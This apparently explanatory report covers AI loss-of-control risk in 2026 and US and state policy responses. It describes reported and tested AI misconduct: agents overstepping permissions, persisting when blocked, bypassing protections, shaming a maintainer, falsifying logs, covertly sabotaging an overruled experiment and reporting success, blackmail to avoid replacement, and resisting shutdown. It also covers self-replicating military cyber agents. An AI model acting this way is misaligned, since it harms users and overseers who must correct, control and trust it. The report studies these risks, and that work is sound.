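On one reading, the incidents are engineering faults. Somebody left an internet connection open, gave an agent a password it didn't need, or set a task that no agent could complete. Companies can correct such mistakes with narrower permissions and better tests, and they would have a stronger reason to do so if they were liable for the damage.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) offers some support for this reading. Of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, 19 involved an open connection from an environment that should have been isolated. Only one, the deletion of a live database, happened in ordinary use. In 20 of the 22, the environment let the agent's action take effect outside its limits. That figure is less striking than it looks, because blocked attempts are rarely reported as incidents.

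An experiment in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) is stronger evidence. It gave agents tasks that they could finish by permitted means. The agents overstepped in 55% of runs when they had both an opportunity to do so and an incomplete version of the rules, and in at most 9.33% without that combination. In ten other kinds of work, the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the rules. Rules can also disappear by accident, because software often shortens an agent's record of a long task to save space. When the shortened record left out the limits on what the agents could do, the agents overstepped in 87% of runs.

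The other reading is that the incidents are early, mild forms of behaviour that would be disastrous in a more capable system. Many of the agents noted in writing that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, so a missing rule can't explain it. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the independent investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

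### From overreach to loss of control

The argument that overreach could lead to loss of control has five steps. A system pursues its task past the limits set for it, persists when blocked, conceals what it has done, gains resources that help it continue, and resists people who try to correct it. There is a philosophical argument that almost any goal would give a capable system reason to seek power, but this is not evidence of what systems have actually done.

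Some of the observations come from ordinary use, and some from developers' tests and training runs in which agents reached real systems. The rest come from contrived tests, in which researchers invent a situation to see whether a model will misbehave.

**Overreach** happens in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X for screenshots and transcripts of AI systems that had acted against their users' wishes or deceived them. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 to 319, while posts that initially looked relevant rose only 1.7-fold. But an AI model did the scoring, some screenshots may be fake, and nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in those months. The count is still good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories,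 though it is weak evidence that agents are becoming more prone to it.

**Persistence** also occurs in real-world use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe coding agents that bypassed protections against deleting files, causing users to lose important ones. In their most serious case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him.

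In developers' tests, agents seem to persist more when a task is impossible. Bouke calculates that each of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as each of the other 700: (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700). Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Participation was about zero at the three lowest reasoning settings and about 7% at the highest.

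In Bouke's mathematical model, an agent is much less likely to cause a breach if it sometimes gives up. Suppose an agent can't finish its task legitimately, 20% of its attempts go beyond its limits, and the environment lets 1% of those through. Each attempt then has a 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2% chance of causing a breach. If the agent never gives up, the chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts is 86% (1 − 0.998^1000). If it also has a 2% chance of stopping at each attempt, the chance that it ever causes a breach is 0.2/(0.2 + 2) = 9%. Tighter permissions delay a persistent agent, but any remaining gap gives it a chance to cause a breach eventually.

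Developers can make it easier for models to stop. Bouke discusses a coding test with contradictory instructions in which GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could refer the task to a person. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abandon its task because a configuration mistake made its abort command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

**Concealment** is harder to establish in real-world use because a false statement may be a mistake, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues include cases in which AI systems appeared to lie to users. The evidence from developers' tests is clearer. In addition to the falsified transcripts at OpenAI, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents tried to tamper with logs.

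The most elaborate example comes from a contrived test in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that had objected to an experiment on another model, and the project lead overruled the objection. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it secretly replaced a file with zeros. The job ran for three hours without making the intended change, and Gemini reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly.

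Gemini did something of this kind covertly in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures. Nobody has observed an agent hiding a plan for months, but if an agent had hidden one successfully, nobody would have noticed.

Agents have **gained resources** in tests that reached real systems, taking passwords and administrator access that they generally used for the task at hand. None of Bouke's 22 incidents involves an agent that kept running on machines beyond its developer's reach. In laboratory studies, models have completed some of the steps needed to copy themselves, but not the whole sequence of obtaining computers, avoiding detection and continuing to run.

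**Resistance to correction** is the part of the chain with the least evidence from real use. The agent that shamed the matplotlib maintainer was trying to reverse his decision, which is a mild form of resistance. The news outlet Rudaw reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI described laboratory tests in which AI systems overrode their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could still lock away the model responsible. Nobody has observed an AI system in the real world successfully resist a developer that was trying to shut it down.

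These observations also come from different models in different conditions. A system that people could not control would need to combine most of these behaviours and do each well.

### What the October 2026 review found

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) identified eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation, autonomous replication and reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend). They then selected 19 studies and assessed whether each one measured the property it claimed to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the test. Three of the researchers scored every study independently and settled disagreements by majority vote.

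A study's evidence was "speculative" if the study had a serious flaw on any of these questions. If it had no serious flaw but mostly called for caution, its evidence made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the evidence pointed the other way. A stronger judgement required good scores on at least two of the three questions, and no study that found evidence for a dangerous property had them.

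Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weakly implausible. Overall, they describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible".

This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. It also depends on the scorers, who were unanimous on 60% of the scores. Stricter scoring would have lowered most of the "weakly plausible" properties to "speculative", although strategic deception would have kept its rating. More generous scoring would have raised strategic deception to "highly plausible".

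Although the review is recent, Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the studies cover models available up to the middle of that year, which excludes every model involved in the 2026 incidents. The finding on situational awareness may already be out of date, since in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs described above, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test.

Uuk and colleagues therefore call their result a baseline for monitoring and warn against treating it as an upper limit on risk. Weak evidence about one generation of models can't rule out dangerous behaviour in a more capable one. They also left out a slower route to loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer oversee them.

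### The blackmail test

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an earlier study led by Lynch, is the best-known contrived test. It put 16 major models into fictional crises, and models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail, corporate espionage and actions that would have killed someone. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) uses the same kind of blackmail scenario. A model named Alex can read a company's email, which shows that the chief executive is having an affair and that an executive plans to replace Alex with a different model. The researchers check whether Alex threatens to reveal the affair.

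Critics object that the scenario leaves the model few choices. Uuk and colleagues point out that only a harmful action would have preserved the model's goal. The model may therefore have been solving the problem it was given, without having any general tendency to protect itself. The wording of the instructions also matters. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that more permissive instructions raised the blackmail rate of one small model from 18% to 68%.

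One reply is that Alex can still behave well, even though the scenario leaves it few ways to avoid replacement. It can accept the decision, refuse to take part or raise concerns through legitimate channels, each of which is a separate outcome in the 2026 experiment. An employee who learns that she is about to lose her job may also have no honest way to keep it, but we would still blame her for blackmail.

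In a different test by Lynch and colleagues, models had to label whether another AI system had followed its instructions. The models had information showing that an accurate label would help train future systems to stop refusing unethical requests. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. That fell to 4.4% when it could decline to label, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same option, still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. The objection seems largely right about how often models misbehave, but it doesn't explain why models sometimes still deceived when they had a permitted alternative.

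Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, which suggests that training can correct this behaviour. But Lynch and colleagues found other failures when they tested models in new situations, so a model that passes a well-known test may still fail a new one.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents had no instructions to attack a real target. A government could skip some of the steps toward loss of control by deliberately building an agent that attacks, hides and spreads.

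Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that governments have reasons to do this. A state gains leverage if it can cut off an enemy's electricity, fuel or water. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Competition would push states to deploy such agents before testing them fully.

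A drone that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to computers around the world and replace any copies that defenders delete. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). Any copies they missed could start copying themselves again.

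A single attack by an AI agent can involve intended harm, unrequested actions and loss of control, even if the agent has neither superhuman intelligence nor a hidden goal. If a state launches the agent against chosen targets, a person intends the harm. If the agent then attacks a hospital that was not among those targets, that action is unrequested. If its operators can't recall it, they have lost control of it.

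Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents could do serious damage even if they are as fragile as some people think, because the WannaCry and NotPetya worms caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. In reply to people who expect defenders to notice such large programs moving between networks, they point out that companies have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time. They also argue that a ban would be difficult to verify and wouldn't stop leaked code from spreading.

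The worms are a weaker precedent than they seem, because each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could run on ordinary computers, while a powerful AI model needs much scarcer specialised chips. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model across distant machines would slow it down, but think well-funded states could solve this within a few years. In 2025 they found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and considered planning a whole operation the weakest part of the technology. Frontier models have since taken over entire simulated networks by themselves, so their doubt about planning is now less convincing. But nobody has publicly shown that an agent can spread and survive as the argument requires.

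*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model used by a government agency could pose the same risk as a disloyal employee, because both have authorised access. Agencies' programmes for detecting disloyal employees don't yet cover AI models.

### Observations that would favour each reading

The number of attempted break-ins is better evidence for deciding between the two readings than the number of successful ones, which would fall under either reading once companies close open connections. Suppose that agents try to leave their test environment 100 times and succeed 50 times. If a new barrier cuts the successes to one but the agents still try 100 times, the drop is due to the barrier rather than a change in the agents' behavior.

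Only 11 of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke reviewed clearly scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%.

The engineering reading would gain support if attempts nearly disappeared whenever agents had solvable tasks, clear rules and an easy way to stop, and if this remained true as models became more capable. It would gain further support if agents that had learned to stop in one kind of task also stopped in unfamiliar ones.

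The view that unrequested actions are an early warning would gain support if more capable models kept taking them under those same conditions. It would be more worrying if agents collected passwords or computing power that their tasks did not require, or behaved well only when they detected a monitor. The strongest evidence would be an agent that acted to stop people from correcting it during ordinary use, rather than in a test that a researcher had built around a shutdown.

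A real case of successful resistance may be impossible to observe safely. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers can't test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, and that people might not detect the most severe incidents or recover from them. Policymakers who wait for such a case may therefore get the evidence too late to act on it.

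## Why does the White House put these risks first?

US officials say that AI already raises national security problems, and they want companies and existing agencies to deal with them without new rules. They therefore concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that break into systems without being told to. President Donald Trump says he has no concerns about human extinction. The administration puts those three risks first among the AI dangers it recognises, but it usually ranks staying ahead of China above reducing any of them.

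### From Paris to the AI Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed his own, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

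Vice President JD Vance defended this approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He told other leaders that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". Hodges (2025) also reports this qualification in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

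The security threats Vance described all came from hostile governments. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to stop them (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He did not discuss biological weapons or AI that acts beyond its instructions.

Vance also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a fair question because a large developer can afford compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up. But a rule can help a company and still protect people, so the company's motive doesn't determine whether the rule is needed.

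The White House gave the dangers more space in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, although most of the plan concerned economic growth and AI adoption (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). For cybersecurity, the plan recommended creating a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats, and preparing to respond when AI systems fail.

The White House's biosecurity proposal was firmer than what it has asked of AI developers. Any institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the White House wanted to enforce this rule rather than rely on voluntary assurances.

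On control, the plan acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It said unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so it proposed research, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems. The White House thus presented poor control mainly as an obstacle to using AI.

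The plan also assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models for cyber risks and for their ability to help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. American models were the most advanced, so the White House expected any dangerous capabilities they had to appear soon in adversaries' models.

The same plan encouraged companies to build open-weight models but let each developer decide whether to release one. The White House valued these models for business and research, and as a way to spread American technology abroad. Developers can't recall such models once they are released, so the administration was putting wider use of American AI ahead of tighter control over who can misuse it.

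### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed his next major order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nearly all of it concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise defending federal computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. It also required the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse where government and companies would look for software vulnerabilities, check them and coordinate patches.

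A second part of the order, on new models, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government systems, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

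The order mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Its only provision on AI agents directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers or obtain data illegally. That could deter criminals, but it gives developers no guidance on agents that break into computers without being instructed to.

PPC Land calls the order a full circle because Trump had returned to a form of the safety review he had abolished. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a continuation of his support for innovation. Both accounts are partly right, since the government would again examine some models before release, but only with the developer's consent and only for cyber abilities.

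deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, collected reactions from ten analysts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. One of them, Raul Brens Jr., doubted that 30 days would be enough, since the government had needed about two months to respond to Mythos. The experience of Project Glasswing supports him, since maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws after six weeks. A month might be enough to protect a few vital systems, but probably not to fix the software that most organisations use.

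### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

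"Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order Trump signed the same day, tells federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". In debates about existential risk, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The accord applies to frontier models generally, so its title doesn't mean that the signatories expect to build superintelligence in that sense or that they agreed on how to control it.

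The accord has four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first layer is internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and use. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

The second layer is an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems the team finds. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board. It oversees the people running the controls, receives reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company corrects any problems.

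These layers could have helped before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's leaders did not act on warning signs that one of its teams had seen weeks earlier. Under the accord's structure, the team's finding should have reached an internal reviewer and then the board committee, which would have had to make sure someone acted on it.

Additional checks help less if they share a weakness. Suppose the internal controls, the internal team and the outside auditor each miss 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2^3). But if they rely on the same incomplete logs, they may miss the same problems, and the combined failure rate could be close to 20%. An outside auditor therefore needs enough access to collect evidence that the company's staff did not select.

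The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, but it creates no new legal requirements. A company that skips an audit breaks a promise but faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the accord as making industry self-regulation the official response to a series of safety failures. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who also signed, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

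### The Super Intelligence Force and its report

A few days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

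The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

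The October announcement listed the report's subjects but gave no findings. By 5 December, 51 of the Force's 120 days had passed, so it would not have missed its deadline even if it had published no conclusions.

Two other tasks are more practical. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and successful attempts to bypass safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports that, according to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

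The June order left out "model control", but the administration now lists it as one of three areas and treats it as a risk in its own right. Still, pairing "control" with "accountability" suggests that officials see unrequested actions mainly as something companies should answer for. That is close to the view that the incidents were engineering faults, and it leaves open whether the same fixes would work on much more capable systems.

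### What officials say about extinction

Reporters asked Trump on 10 September whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, after employees at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned of it. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He was worried that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Trump has also called warnings of AI doom a hoax.

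Bessent has been less categorical. In October he criticised AI leaders for "alarmism without solutions", which he said was not leadership. Someone could make that criticism and still think the danger was real. When an interviewer asked him about executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

Bessent also discussed AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in September, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). They talked about rogue AI agents and about non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, which are much the same dangers that the administration emphasises at home.

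Clayton and the other leaders of the Force have focused on how companies behave. They warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and said the same of delayed notification and inadequate corrective action. On the day of the accord, Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

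None of these remarks explains why extinction is unlikely. To understand the administration's priorities, we have to combine the reasons officials give for their policies with those analysts infer.

### Visible incidents

The first inferred reason is that officials respond to dangers they can see. In the Atlantic Council collection, Nitansha Bansal argues that the administration was right to focus on cyber capabilities because those risks are more immediate and directly relevant to national security. She and several other contributors think Mythos prompted the June order. The order doesn't mention Mythos or any particular incident, but it gave the Treasury a leading role in the clearinghouse. That fits this explanation, because Bessent had urgently summoned the heads of the largest banks when Anthropic announced Mythos.

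Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also attributes the change to evidence of rogue behaviour by advanced models. This is a weaker explanation of the June order, because the order includes no measures against such behaviour. It fits the September accord much better, since Mascellino notes that the accord's wording on unintended access followed disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

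Biological weapons are an exception to this pattern. The White House proposed mandatory DNA screening in July 2025, although there had been no publicly known attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help. Officials can evidently act before a danger causes harm, at least when the danger is familiar and a practical remedy is available.

Incidents are a good guide to harms that happen often, because they show officials which defences failed and whether a new measure works, but they are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose small cyberattacks cost a country $1 billion every year, while a very large one has a 1% chance each year of costing $1 trillion. The large attack's expected cost is $10 billion a year, ten times that of the small ones. Yet there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that it won't happen in the next ten years, so officials who went only by incidents would probably rank it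 below the small attacks.

### Agencies that already have a mandate

Another reason, inferred from the documents, is that the government can address cyberattacks and biological weapons through existing agencies, laws and research funding. The June order uses agencies that already protect computer networks and laws that already prohibit breaking into them. The Action Plan's DNA proposal would work through conditions on research funding. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton's Force is also concentrating on existing law. No comparable agency has long been responsible for preventing a permanent loss of control to AI.

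This makes quick action easier, but it is little evidence of which danger is greatest. It can also give a task to an agency with other interests. Jen Roberts, another Atlantic Council analyst, expects the NSA's classified tests to give the United States an advantage in offensive hacking as well as defence. An agency that finds a model useful for attacks may not want to publish everything it learns about them.

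Klare describes a further motive for a more cautious policy, one that has more to do with government control over companies than with control over AI. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". A presidential memorandum of 6 June then allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly acted against administration policy. The same memorandum required thorough testing of AI for national security work and banned its use for unlawful surveillance.

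An agency also needs staff and money to carry out its mandate. Sara Ann Brackett thinks the new clearinghouse will cause confusion, because the government already has a National Vulnerability Database with a historically large backlog, and two agencies have duplicated some of each other's work on vulnerabilities. Safa Shahwan Edwards points out that small hospitals and utilities may lack the staff to use the tools the order offers them. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues more broadly that the government is losing expertise and needs to rebuild it now.

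The Action Plan had made CAISI the lead evaluator of frontier models, but the June order created a separate process for cyber tests under the NSA. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House technology policy adviser, warned that companies might not know which agency to work with. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

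The Associated Press said the reporting arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration that wants American models to win has a reason to prefer favourable test results, and staff who report to it may feel pressure to provide them. But closer contact could help a serious warning reach the president sooner. The arrangement alone doesn't prove that anyone has changed a result, though outsiders would find it easier to trust the centre if it published its methods and findings as far as security allowed.

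### Leaving responsibility to the companies

Officials state this reason openly. Bessent said that "the people at the labs" must accept responsibility for the risks, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The argument has some force because developers know their own models best, can change them without waiting for Congress, and cause many of the problems. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra shows that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety.

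Kit Conklin, also at the Atlantic Council, defends the voluntary framework because he thinks it lets the government study the most dangerous models while protecting companies' secrets and avoiding broad licensing rules that would slow American developers. Voluntary cooperation can also start before legislators agree on how to define or test a frontier model.

Critics reply that companies are most likely to break a voluntary promise when they have the most to lose by keeping it. DeBlanc-Knowles says it is easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market rather than waiting for a federal process. Steven Tiell argues that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to settle who is liable or who must report an incident. He adds that because the cyber tests are secret, hospitals and local governments will have to act on assessments they cannot check.

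They had evidence from the summer of 2026. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, and Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper asked. Basu notes that, on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An accord could improve this record if its signatories feared embarrassment or expected a law to follow; otherwise, they would have less reason to comply.

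Bessent also overlooks competitive pressure when he advises worried executives to simply slow down. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to release a model now or test it for another month. If both release now or both wait, they split a market worth 100, so each gets 50. If only one waits, it gets 20 and its rival gets 80. Releasing now also costs a developer 10 in expected damage.

If its rival waits, a developer earns 80 − 10 = 70 by releasing early and 50 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the developer earns 50 − 10 = 40 by also releasing early and 20 by waiting. Each developer therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. But when both release early, each earns 40, so a rule that made both wait would leave them better off, with 50 each. Some AI executives may want regulation for this reason, although Vance may also be right to suspect that large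 companies use rules to keep out smaller rivals.

### The argument from competition with China

Officials' most common reason is that the United States must not fall behind China. The Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance", and Trump estimated in September that the American lead was about a year. Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese."

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the most capable AI will bring great military and economic power, and that the country with less of it will be at the other's mercy. The second is that safety rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If both are true, strict rules could make the world more dangerous, because China would gain power and its models would spread with weaker safeguards. Bessent says Chinese models can be 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lack guardrails.

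The first assumption is plausible, especially for cyberattacks. An intelligence service with an agent that can take over well-protected networks would have an advantage over a service without such an agent. It is less certain how long the advantage would last. Klare quotes the former defence official Michael Sulmeyer, who thinks China may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many US policymakers hope.

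China has more formal controls on releasing models than the United States does, so the second assumption is too simple. In the Atlantic Council collection, Matt Petit describes Chinese requirements for safety evaluations before release and for official approval, which also enforces political conformity. These rules may do little to prevent dangerous behaviour by agents, but they show that a country can review its models before release and still compete. Petit adds that once a model has approval, the Chinese government pushes companies to adopt it quickly.

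How much a rule would shrink the American lead also depends on what it delays. If every US model came out 30 days later and companies kept working on the next one while they waited, a 12-month lead would shrink to about 11 months and then stay there. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would reduce the lead by more than a month every year. Screening DNA orders or patching hospital computers wouldn't necessarily slow frontier model development at all. Competition with China is therefore a stronger objection to a long halt in research than to most measures aimed at near-term risks.

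A lead in AI also helps against some dangers more than others. It could help the United States find its own vulnerabilities before a rival does, or deter an attack, but it would do much less against a highly capable American AI agent that nobody could stop. If developers can't yet control such agents reliably, moving faster leaves them less time to learn how. People who see a hostile government with better AI as the main danger will therefore tend to favour racing more than people who think nobody can yet control such AI.

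The administration's choices suggest that it ranks the speed of American AI development above safeguards. It proposed making DNA screening a condition of federal funding and ordered agencies to improve their cyber defences, neither of which would hold back American developers much. Where a safeguard might delay a new model, it has relied on voluntary access and on promises with no penalty for breaking them.

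Stan reports that the United States, despite competing with China, plans to propose a system for warning it about serious AI incidents, so that both governments can act before a problem spreads. But Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

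## How do laws, other governments and AI companies rank the risks?

Few official texts rank the risks from frontier AI. Most set a threshold, based on either the amount of harm or the AI's level of ability, and name cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control as ways to reach it. Nearly all of them would cover human extinction, but none sets a separate threshold for it.

### California and New York

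Later American proposals take their numbers from SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

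Loss of control therefore has the same legal status as weapons and cyberattacks. But the law does not distinguish between an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills everyone on Earth. Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths, tens of thousands of times higher than California's.

The definition also leaves out much of the cyber harm that AI causes now. If a gang uses a model to extort $1 million from each of 5,000 clinics, the total is $5 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. And because the gang directs the attacks, they may not count as conduct without human oversight. The NCSC found that AI has so far mostly made familiar attacks cheaper, and the harm from such attacks adds up across many incidents.

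A risk also doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the idea of uplift.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must define the capability thresholds they use, but the law doesn't set their level or require anyone to stop when a model reaches them. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, in training or tests.

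The law sets a high threshold for reporting an incident. Nobody died in the breach of Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" would not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but it is debatable whether that would meet the fourth definition.

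New York's RAISE Act originally covered harms with 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, from the New York State Senate, adopts California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

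An earlier version of California's SB 53 also had a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither legislature explained the choice of 50 in its findings. The number probably came more from drafting and negotiation than from any estimate of what AI might do.

### The European Union

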